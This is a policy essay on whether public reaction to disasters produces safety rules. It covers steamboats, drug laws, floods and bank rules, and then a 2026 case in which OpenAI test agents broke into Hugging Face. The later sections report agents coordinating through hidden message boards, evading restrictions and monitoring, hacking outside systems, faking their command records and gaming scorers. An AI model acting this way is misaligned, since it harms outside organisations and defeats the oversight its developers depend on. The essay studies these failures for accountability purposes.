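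Around 1850, owners were also adopting a pump that kept water flowing into the boilers while a boat was docked, which is when most explosions happened. The pump could explain part of the drop, but the economists found no significant effect when they moved the date of the supposed change to 1848 or 1850, which favours the law as the explanation. The law's effect may have shrunk with time. In 1853 explosions were 77 per cent below the rate implied by the earlier trend, and in 1860 they were 42 per cent below it.

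Langlois and colleagues were answering the historian John Burke, whose 1966 article *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* described boiler explosions as the failure of an unregulated industry. They argue that steamboat boilers were about as dangerous per mile as cars were for most of the twentieth century, and that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules. The correction is fair, but it doesn't count against public reaction, because Congress had ordered the research in response to the *Helen McGregor* explosion. The research took a long time to reach anyone who ran a boiler. The institute's report had a separate printing of only 500 copies, and a government summary, with a printing of 10,000, did not appear until 1849.

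If a law as strong as the 1852 one had been in force from 1839 and had prevented even half of the deaths, it would have saved nearly 800 people. Steamboats remained dangerous after 1852. *Steamboat Act of 1838 and 1852*, a thread on a mariners' forum, includes an estimate that more people died on the *Sultana*, which exploded on the Mississippi in 1865, than on the *Titanic*.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide and thalidomide

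In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and the company had checked the mixture's flavour but not its safety. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* puts the deaths at 71 adults and 34 children. The victims had taken the medicine for complaints as minor as a sore throat.

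Selling an untested medicine was legal. A 1906 law let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) police claims about ingredients, but companies did not need its approval to sell a new drug. The FDA could seize this one only because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. In June 1938, about eight months after the deaths, Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required manufacturers to file an application with evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

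The new procedure had its most famous success more than twenty years later. A West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women. In 1960 an American company applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who handled the application, thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and kept asking for more. She had not approved the drug when the German company withdrew it in November 1961, after doctors had linked it to severe birth defects. Thalidomide injured thousands of children in other countries but only a small number in the United States, where some of the injured children's mothers had received samples that the American company gave to doctors for supposed trials.

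The reaction to a disaster that killed a hundred people had therefore built the institution that largely prevented the next one. Kelsey's first serious worry about thalidomide was nerve damage in adults, but she did not need to identify the real danger, birth defects, because the company had to show that the drug was safe. The general procedure that Congress created in 1938 worked against a danger that nobody there had foreseen, which is a strong point in favour of reactive accountability.

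However, Kelsey's delay succeeded partly because people in other countries were taking the drug. In Arrow and Fisher's terms, waiting had value because new information arrived from injured children in Germany, Britain and Australia. If every country had held the drug back, somebody would have had to discover the danger through tests on pregnant animals, which were not routine.

Congress was considering bills to replace the 1906 law years before anyone took the elixir, so the 1937 deaths don't fully explain the 1938 Act. Senate committees held hearings on such bills in December 1933, early 1934 and March 1935, and a House subcommittee held twelve days of hearings in the summer of 1935. Political scientists use the term "tragedy narrative" for accounts in which a dramatic event alarms the public and the outcry makes politicians regulate. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter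 and Sin, 2007) describes this narrative as common among scholars and re-examines it through the 1938 Act.

The FDA was campaigning too. FDA's *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* describes how journalists and consumer groups helped push a reluctant Congress towards a new law after Franklin Roosevelt's election. After the deaths, according to ACSH, an American advocacy group, mothers of the victims wrote to Roosevelt and women's organisations rallied behind the bill. Congress therefore had a draft, organised supporters and an agency that wanted the powers when the disaster came. Steamboat passengers had nothing comparable for most of the 1820s and 1830s. But by the time the *Moselle* exploded in 1838, the Senate had passed a bill, so the House could take it up.

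The deaths still mattered a great deal, and seem to have changed both when the law passed and what it contained. Four years of campaigning had not produced a law, and the main aims listed in the FDA's history, such as factory inspections and control of advertising, do not include review of new drugs before sale. Someone who distrusts regulators can read the same events less favorably. Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of a later book by Carpenter, stresses his evidence that FDA officials exploited opportunities to expand their influence. On either reading, people who were ready before the disaster did much to determine its results.

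Even a failure that kills no one can lead to a new institution. In 1988 a graduate student accidentally released the Morris Worm, a self-replicating program that halted about a tenth of the early internet within a day. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026), the incident so alarmed the US Defense Department's research agency that it led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team.

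### Reforms that faded, shrank or went too far

Other reactions achieved less. *Policy Shock*, a comparative study of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, finds that governments' responses range from cosmetic measures that hide inaction to tighter standards. Even a serious response may not last until the next disaster.

After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees. The planned completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991, and then to 2008. Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005 and killed more than a thousand people. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found signs that public concern faded after Katrina as well. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2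 per cent of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two polls asked slightly different questions, so the fall is probably smaller than it looks, but that difference is unlikely to explain all of it.

Legislators can also undo a reform deliberately. The financial panic of 2008 set off the worst global recession since the 1930s, according to Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) in the introduction to *Policy Shock*. Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which placed banks with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision. In 2018, Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion, though the Federal Reserve could still apply some of the stricter rules to banks above $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, collapsed in March 2023. In its own review, the Federal Reserve partly blamed the looser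 rules and gentler supervision.

The bank's managers had also handled the risk of rising interest rates very badly, and it is unclear whether the original rules would have stopped them. Even so, the rollback shows a weakness in relying on public reaction. As a reform keeps working, fewer people remember why they wanted it, while the banks that pay for it are reminded of the cost every year.

Critics of the response to Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident that did the public little harm, argue that it went too far. Regulators tightened operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own body to inspect plants and compare their performance. These steps are hard to call excessive, since operators' mistakes had made the accident worse. The critics object mainly to the decline in reactor construction that followed. Utilities cancelled many planned reactors in the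 early 1980s, and regulators did not approve the construction of another new one until 2012. Coal plants supplied much of the electricity instead, and coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting the accidents. These deaths provoke much less public reaction than the accident did because they don't disrupt anyone's routine.

The accident was only one cause, however. Utilities had been cancelling orders since the mid-1970s, because electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected and reactors had become more expensive to build. Showing that the reaction went too far would also require knowing how many accidents the new rules prevented. No American power reactor has had a comparable accident since, but that could be because the rules worked or because the risk was small all along.

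### Which disasters change policy

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden disaster that draws attention to a problem. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Such events draw attention more easily than they change policy. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* examines when governments do change policy, and its account of natural hazards is discouraging.

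Engineers and planners have long argued for mitigation, which means reducing the damage from future disasters, for example by enforcing better building codes or keeping houses off floodplains. Congress created a grant programme for mitigation in 1988, but states received the money only after a disaster, and the programme's spending up to mid-1996 came to less than 2 per cent of general disaster relief. Rebuilding is the best time to do things differently, but it is also when residents most want their old lives back, and Birkland finds that they pay little attention to the next disaster.

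He explains this partly by the lack of any social movement around the threat of earthquakes or floods, which leaves mitigation as the concern of a small professional community. He borrows the phrase "policy without publics" to describe this. Project Impact, a federal programme begun in 1997 to help communities prepare, shows how easily such a policy can be ended. It seemed to be making progress, but the Bush administration ended it in 2001, and few local supporters fought for it. According to Healy and Malhotra, an earthquake struck near Seattle, a participating city, on the day of the cancellation, and some people credited the programme with limiting the damage. The attacks of 11 September a few months later showed that a new disaster can displace the lessons of an old one, as terrorism crowded out most other kinds of preparation.

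Public reaction has an advantage when a company causes a disaster, because there is somebody to blame. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, after bills on liability for spills had stalled for more than a decade. As with boilers and drugs, legislators already had proposals before the disaster. Reaction seems to work best when a sudden event has an obvious culprit and people have already worked out a remedy. Slow crises fit this pattern less well. Covid-19 had killed more than two million people by early 2021, and DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues argue in *During Disaster* that the idea of a focusing event needs refining to explain a crisis that lasts so long.

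### What voters reward

Elected officials decide whether a disaster leads to lasting protection, so it matters which actions voters reward. Healy and Malhotra tested this with data from more than 3,000 American counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they totaled federal spending on disaster relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood control, over the three years before each election. They checked how each type of spending related to the vote share of the president's party. Their method compares each county with itself over time and removes national swings, so lasting differences between counties, such as party loyalty or climate, do not distort the result.

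Voters rewarded relief spending but not preparedness spending. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain there of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and even the most favourable value within the margin of error was less than a sixth of the estimate for relief.

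Yet preparedness was very good value. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it prevented about $7.37 of damage within a single four-year election cycle. They put the total value at about $15, after allowing for interest and the gradual decay of flood defences and similar measures. The estimate is rough, with a margin of error on the first figure from about $1.60 to $13, but even the low end exceeds the dollar spent. A separate study that Birkland cites found a return of $4 for each dollar spent on mitigation. These averages may overstate the return on the next project, because governments probably start with the most urgent ones.

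Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent about $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Its spending on preparedness for each dollar of relief fell from 28 cents before the 1988 election to about 5 cents before the 2004 election, and most of those 5 cents went on firefighting grants intended largely for dealing with terrorism. A county received about 1.8 per cent more relief for each extra percentage point of the vote it had given the president's party at the previous election.

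Healy and Malhotra examined why voters rewarded relief spending but not preparedness spending. Short-sightedness did not seem to explain it, because spending just before the election had about the same effect as spending over the whole three years. Who received the money did matter, since voters rewarded payments to individuals but not relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending goes on shared needs, so they could not tell from the data whether voters would reward preparedness money paid to individuals.

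Other political scientists doubt that voters are indifferent to prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, point out that Healy and Malhotra measured election results and did not ask voters what they wanted. In their own national surveys, a large majority of Americans supported more spending on prevention even when it meant higher taxes or less relief. Respondents also rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. People may give survey answers that make them look good, but many respondents brought up prevention before the interviewers had mentioned it. Ballot measures on prevention also passed as often as those on other subjects. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, 64 per cent of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, including majorities in counties that would gain little from it.

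Both findings can be true, because people may want prevention without knowing which politician provided it. Disaster relief gets news coverage, but a reinforced levee that holds does not. Gilens and colleagues favour this explanation, and cite evidence that state legislators underestimate how much their constituents care about prevention. If this explanation is right, better publicity could help. Until then, politicians who prevent disasters can expect little or no reward, in line with Healy and Malhotra's finding of none.

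These studies cover floods and storms rather than companies, and electoral incentives may differ when there is a culprit to punish. Voters also don't neglect every kind of preparation. After the September 2001 attacks, the government spent heavily on airport security, and Healy and Malhotra suggest it may have spent too much. Passengers could see the screening, and they remembered the attacks. When an inspector makes a chemical company replace its pipes before they fail, the public doesn't see the work and has no disaster to remember.

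### Disasters missing from the record

The historical cases make public reaction look more effective than it is. Someone who starts from a list of famous safety laws will usually find a disaster behind each one and may conclude that disasters bring laws, but the list omits the disasters that brought none. Researchers can avoid this bias by starting from disasters, as Birkland did, or from all counties, whether or not a disaster happened there, as Healy and Malhotra did.

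People can study only disasters that somebody survived, and no research design removes this second bias. Suppose a hundred isolated countries each adopt a dangerous technology. In ninety of them, the first failure kills a few hundred people, and the government then regulates the technology well. In the other ten, the first failure destroys the country and its records. A historian who visits the surviving countries will find ninety successful reactions out of ninety, although the true figure is ninety out of a hundred.

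The error in that example is small, and in practice neighbours often record what happened to a country that collapsed. But if a failure anywhere would kill everyone, the historian can exist only in a world where it has not happened, so the record will contain no such failure whether the yearly risk has been one in a million or one in a hundred. Philosophers disagree about whether survival is still some evidence that the risk was low. Even if it is, it cannot show how well courts and legislatures would respond to such a failure, because none has ever faced one.

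In the recorded cases, the harm from each failure had also stopped long before Congress did anything about the cause. A burst boiler did no further damage, and inspectors recovered most of the elixir before anyone could drink it. Whether the law took eight months or fourteen years therefore made no difference to those victims, and the delay mattered only to people in later accidents, such as passengers on other boats. If an organism or a computer program were still spreading, the harm from the first failure would keep growing while Congress deliberated.

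## Near misses as triggers, and the AI incidents of 2026

Public reaction can't undo a catastrophe, but it may prevent one if people act on an earlier near miss. People in AI policy call an event that prompts such action a warning shot. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI later called the break-in a warning shot. The following months are the best test so far of whether a small AI failure leads people to prevent a larger one.

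### What makes an event a warning shot

Many near misses do not serve as warnings. A near miss counts as a warning shot only if people outside the organisation responsible see it, attribute it to the technology that caused it, take it as a sign of a larger danger, and respond in a way that fits that danger.

An event can fail at any of these points. Everyone would notice a pandemic, but it might be very hard to attribute to AI. Scientists still disagree about where Covid-19 came from, and even if they traced a new virus to a particular laboratory, they would have to show that AI had made a real difference there. An armed drone that picks its own targets is easier to attribute, but armies have been automating weapons in small steps for decades, and each step looks only slightly different from the last. If hackers used AI to shut down a waterworks, the government might respond by buying AI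 systems to defend other waterworks, which would do nothing about the risk of losing control of AI.

The explosion at the Soviet nuclear plant at Chernobyl in April 1986 nearly passed every test. The Soviet authorities kept quiet, but two days later workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation, and the Soviets had to admit the accident. By late September, governments had agreed two treaties, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on helping after it. They could move this fast because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and lawyers to draft treaties, and the Soviet Union was a member. Neither treaty required anyone to build a safer reactor. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan had the same top rating on the international severity scale but led only to a non-binding plan.

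### Hopes and doubts about small failures

Early writers on AI risk often expected a dangerous system to look safe until it was strong enough to win, so people would get no warning. Two features of current AI give some reason to doubt this. Companies replace their models every few months, so a model with harmful goals might act before it is strong enough to succeed, because it would soon be replaced. Models' abilities are also uneven, so one that can write an excellent computer virus may badly misjudge whether anyone will notice it. In both cases, people would probably see clumsy failures before a successful attempt.

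Hopeful people also argue that governments find it hard to justify expensive rules against something that has never happened. After a near miss, a legislator can ask colleagues to respond to an event rather than a forecast. Some think a near miss is unnecessary, because politicians would be among the victims of an AI catastrophe, and governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one.

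Sceptics reply that people may miss a warning. Suppose an AI system that schedules maintenance for power companies starts skipping inspections to meet its targets, and substations fail in six cities over one summer. Officials blame the heat in one city, old equipment in another and a contractor in a third. By the time an engineer finds the common cause, most people have settled on an explanation and lost interest. Repeated incidents can also make people less alarmed, since the tenth strange AI incident is less surprising than the first.

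Some campaigners for stricter AI rules make a more basic objection, which is that people take an accident as a warning only if they conclude that something worse is coming. Whether they conclude this depends largely on what they believed before.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI agents will become impossible to control within a few years. She thinks an agent was 50 per cent likely to have escaped from a test by now if that is true, and 10 per cent likely if it is not. When an agent does escape, her estimate should rise to about 36 per cent (0.05 ÷ 0.14). Her colleague also starts from 10 per cent, but he believes AI companies are so careless that an escape was 50 per cent likely either way. His estimate should stay at 10 per cent, because he sees the escape as evidence only of carelessness.

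The two of them disagree about why an agent would escape, so a good investigation could narrow their disagreement. The objection also applies to the steamboat and drug laws, whose supporters had concluded that the danger was general before disasters helped them win. People who hope for a warning shot still have to argue beforehand that the danger is general.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

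An AI agent is a model that uses tools such as a web browser to work through a task in many steps, without a person directing each one. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit security flaws. According to its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI used weaker safeguards in these tests than in its public products because it wanted to know what the models could do. It meant each agent to work alone, without internet access.

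The first signs of trouble came during training in May, when agents began leaving notes for one another in a system that OpenAI used to distribute software. Some also used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' message board, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the system out. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. The managers who dealt with the outage did not know that the message board existed.

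By 8 July agents had found a new way to leave messages. Many of them had tasks that may have had no solution, and they looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the new message board were among those 198.

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents, which sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website lets people share AI models and data.

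The agents already had a general method for producing correct answers, but they had read a paper about the test and inferred that the scoring software would check whether they had obtained the answers in the intended way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents noted in their recorded reasoning that attacking an outside company went beyond the task, and they went ahead anyway.

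The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI had not yet connected it with its own tests. Until 19 July, agents were also moving through OpenAI's internal network, where they gained full control of a group of research computers. An alert that day prompted an investigation. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for credentials to be cancelled and was told they already had been.

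OpenAI reported that the attack had no effect on its services or its customers' data. But several hundred agents had spent days inside another company's systems before their developer knew, and the same abilities could have done much more harm at a hospital or a power company.

### What companies did and what authorities compelled

OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, the day after it discovered the connection. It locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed training runs for its most advanced models. In the following weeks, according to Axios, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Anthropic's cases involved three organisations and went back to April. OpenAI's admission may have encouraged the others to search their records, as people who believe near misses prompt action would expect.

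OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's. It was still holding back Astra, its next major model, but began releasing it on 3 September. Later that month, after another agent got round its internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause training of its most capable models with tools. By the end of September it had also delayed launching its newest model, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

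Others in the industry wanted a broader response. The Associated Press reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for AI companies to slow down so safety measures could catch up. He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* mentions several calls from employees and executives for government intervention.

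On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. The next day the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, confirmed that it was investigating AI companies (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

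Public authorities began to act in late August, when Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena and other states asked it to preserve documents. On 10 September, Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had opened an inquiry. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes separate demands for information from senators of both parties. Ignoring a senator's letter can embarrass a company, but the letter alone does not oblige it to answer.

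The FTC had more power, and in mid-October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The intrusion may not have prompted the investigation, which began in the summer and had been under way for months, according to the New York Post.

California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena in October and sued OpenAI on 16 November. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The suit claims that OpenAI misled people about safety and that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community. No court has ruled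 on these allegations, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stresses.

The pauses and delays were therefore OpenAI's own decisions, as far as the public record shows. The authorities used their compulsory powers to obtain information, and California asked a court to go further.

### One event, several lessons

OpenAI, California and one of METR's investigators drew different lessons from the intrusion. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for the whole world about what capable agents can do without proper safeguards. The company expected many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. It proposed spending more on monitoring and isolation, and slowing progress when safeguards fall behind.

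Bonta mocked talk of rogue AI as science fiction. He called the attack the predictable result of a company culture that puts growth before safety. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that it was "entirely foreseeable". On this view, the danger comes from a careless company, and a court can deal with it by making the company change how it works. OpenAI's spokesman objected that the suit singled out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had found.

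Hawley drew on both readings. He called OpenAI's leaders "reckless" and cited recent warnings that AI could threaten human existence (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, a METR investigator who had studied the transcripts, gave her personal view that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She compared it with known cases from six months earlier, in which single agents cheated by editing tests or opening answer files. In July, hundreds of agents cooperated for days, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the others. She argued that after one more jump of that size, agents might try to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company. She expected frontier agents to be capable of this within about six months.

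Her percentage is an impression, as she makes fairly clear, and she extrapolates it from a single jump. Some readers doubted that the later steps to a takeover could happen nearly that soon. One suggested a simpler description, that the system was trying very hard to finish a task and found that communicating and hiding information helped.

Cotra has better evidence for the narrower claim that this might be the last warning so easy to read. The agents researched ways to alter the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained entries in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. These were small trials aimed at the scoring software, but the same trick would mislead a human investigator. If agents get better at it, or if a company hides what it finds, a more serious event might be harder to detect than this one.

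OpenAI's own account of the signs it missed strongly supports Bonta's reading. But a culture peculiar to OpenAI cannot explain why Anthropic's and Meta's models also hacked real systems. The most likely explanation is that capable agents tend to get around weak restrictions and that OpenAI was slow to notice. A court order against OpenAI could help it notice sooner, but would not change other companies' agents.

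### Incidents that outsiders did not see

Hugging Face had its own security staff and disclosed the break-in within five days of the main attack. Notice came much later in an Australian case. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. The access to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, took place on 18 June, but the government did not hear of it until 10 September, twelve weeks later.

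OpenAI may have discovered the access late, since it reviewed its models' past activity and notified the organisations affected after July, so the delay does not prove that it hid anything. But the Australian public could not have reacted in July or August to something its government did not know about. When a victim does not detect an intrusion, how soon it finds out depends on how quickly the developer searches its own records and how soon it decides to disclose what it finds.

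There may have been many such cases. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint states that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests. Most of these incidents may have been trivial. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report based on NBC News, adds that OpenAI had made only 27 of them public.

The gap between 80 and 27 matters for learning from near misses. Suppose each incident people hear about has a 5 per cent chance of leading to adequate rules. If they hear about 27, the chance that none does is about 25 per cent (0.95²⁷). If they hear about 80, that chance falls to less than 2 per cent. People get used to incidents, so later ones would probably have a smaller chance of leading to rules. Even so, hiding two-thirds of the warnings could waste much of the protection they offer.

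An outside investigation can uncover more, but OpenAI set limits on METR's. METR's two staff members and their colleague spent six days at the company's offices. OpenAI chose the period in scope, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first escapes during training and the later break-in to its own network. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR stated that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it accepted free computing credits and used about $400,000 worth.

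METR's investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they acknowledged that this affected some of their drafting and editing choices. They stood by their conclusions and praised OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand complete transcripts. But a forum that has to worry about being invited back is weak by Bovens's definition, because it can ask questions and pass judgment only for as long as the company finds this acceptable.

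A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, for these terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American air crash investigators have, and a law requiring it after sufficiently severe incidents. METR has also asked for more, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes its proposal for inquiries into what caused an incident and whether the developer's remedy would work. METR admits that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

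### How people responded to 962 earlier incidents

The Hugging Face intrusion received far more attention than most AI failures. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. The database's founders modelled it on aviation safety records, which professional investigators write, but volunteers and editors build it mostly from news stories.

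Since 2023 the database's editors have tagged reports in which a developer, or an organisation using its system, publicly responds to an incident. Richards and colleagues read the 163 tagged reports, which covered 48 incidents, and found only five official responses that an organisation had volunteered. Most of the others were comments that a journalist or regulator had asked for, or reactions from victims, campaigners and politicians. In the five volunteered responses, the organisations promised to learn and improve but did not explain what they had learned or what they would do differently.

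Incidents did not seem more likely to draw a response when people knew whom to blame. The same known organisation had built and used the system in almost 45 per cent of all incidents, but in only 33 per cent of those with tagged responses. Nobody knew who had built or used the system in 9.4 per cent of all incidents, but this was true of 29 per cent of those with tagged responses. Most of this last group involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people. After fake nude pictures of girls circulated at a New Jersey high school, for example, parents organised and pressed the school to act, the police investigated, and politicians took up the issue.

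This complicates the second condition for latent public authority, that people trace the harm to an actor. The parents in New Jersey could demand a general law against such pictures without knowing who had made them. They needed to recognise a common problem and find one another, which is closer to Dewey's account of a public than to Berle's. It also helped that anyone can understand a fake nude photograph, whereas an agent escaping from a test is harder to understand.

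The victim's identity may also affect the response. Microsoft responded with a blog post when its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages in 2016, but opened a formal inquiry within a month when it later harmed an organisation. Richards and colleagues treat this pattern as tentative. If it holds, harm to Hugging Face was unusually likely to prompt a response, because it was a well-known company that could speak for itself.

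The numbers cover incidents in a database, not AI incidents in general. News outlets favour surprising stories, and almost all the reports are in English. The editors began tagging responses only in 2023, so 48 out of 962 understates how often people respond. The study is better evidence about which incidents get a response than about how many do.

### The response against the six conditions

The intrusion easily met the condition that the public can still act after the harm and has something left to repair, since courts, legislatures and Hugging Face all carried on as before. It met other conditions less well.

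People have to notice a disturbance before they react to it, and this intrusion interrupted very little. Most people could learn of it only because the two companies published statements. People do seem worried about AI in general. CBS News cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep it under human control. Without earlier answers to the same questions, these figures cannot show that the intrusion changed anyone's mind. Voters who want protection also may not reward the politicians who provide it, as with flood defences.

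Tracing the intrusion to its source went well largely because OpenAI cooperated. The decisive evidence was in OpenAI's own records, and the company published the connection a day after finding it. If it had said nothing, Hugging Face might have been left looking for human hackers.

Authorities have the power to compel developers, but they have had to use general laws on consumer protection and public nuisance, which carry small civil penalties. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, a defendant would owe $200,000, about half the value of the computing credits that METR used to investigate one of them. If it counted each of the 700 attacking agents, the sum would be $1.75 million. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits, would matter much more.

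Governments must also be willing to use their power, and the signs are mixed. President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development. The chairman of the FTC, which is investigating the companies, also belongs to a White House task force that Engadget describes as aimed more at American industry leadership than at regulation. Encouragingly, California sued the industry's best-known company even though the state depends heavily on the industry. According to the Los Angeles Times, California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

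The authorities acted quickly by historical standards. Congress took about eight months to pass a law after the elixir deaths, and California went to court four months after the intrusion. But AI companies move quickly too. OpenAI began releasing Astra less than eight weeks after the attack. Engadget reported that in October Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites, and one sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI found that month that agents working inside the company could switch off its monitoring. Companies may be finding more incidents because they are looking harder, but the problem had clearly not gone away. If Cotra's forecast is right, agents could be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027, probably well before California's case ends.

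The last condition is that a developer expects a reaction and cares about it beforehand. After the intrusion, OpenAI paused training and held back a model before any authority told it to. Outsiders can't tell whether it feared lawsuits and new laws, its managers were alarmed by what their agents had done, or both.

OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade before the intrusion, as Bonta pointed out in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Its staff then saw a series of near misses, which began more than six weeks before the attack when agents first got round their restrictions. As far as the staff knew, these events had harmed nobody outside the company, and OpenAI kept testing. When the staff on call decided on 27 June that nothing needed to stop, they did not have to justify the decision to anyone outside the company who could overrule it.

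## Institutions that act before harm: licences, safety cases and audits

Makers of new drugs and operators of British oil platforms must first convince an outside body that it is safe to go on, and that body can refuse permission. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff could make that decision themselves.

### Licences

A licence requirement makes an activity illegal until an agency permits it, and makes the applicant supply the proof. A company with a new drug first sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results, and the agency has thirty days to block trials on people. The company then usually runs three rounds of trials, on tens, hundreds and then thousands of people, and submits the results. FDA doctors and statisticians check whether the drug is safe and whether well-controlled trials show that it works, often by reanalysing the raw data. If the evidence falls short, they send the company a list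 of defects. The company can run another trial, ask for a hearing or give up, but it cannot sell the drug unless the FDA approves it.

The default when the agency does nothing also matters. Under the 1938 Act, an application took effect after sixty days unless the FDA objected. In 1962, after thalidomide, Congress required companies to wait for approval and to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. An overworked agency that might have let a bad drug through under the old rule is more likely to delay a good one under the new rule.

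The owner of an American nuclear plant has traditionally needed a permit to build it and a licence to operate it. The owner must analyse possible accidents and show that the design would keep radiation outside the site under legal limits. The regulator's engineers question the analysis, a separate committee of experts reviews it, and opponents can contest it at a hearing. If the regulator refuses the operating licence, the owner cannot run the finished plant.

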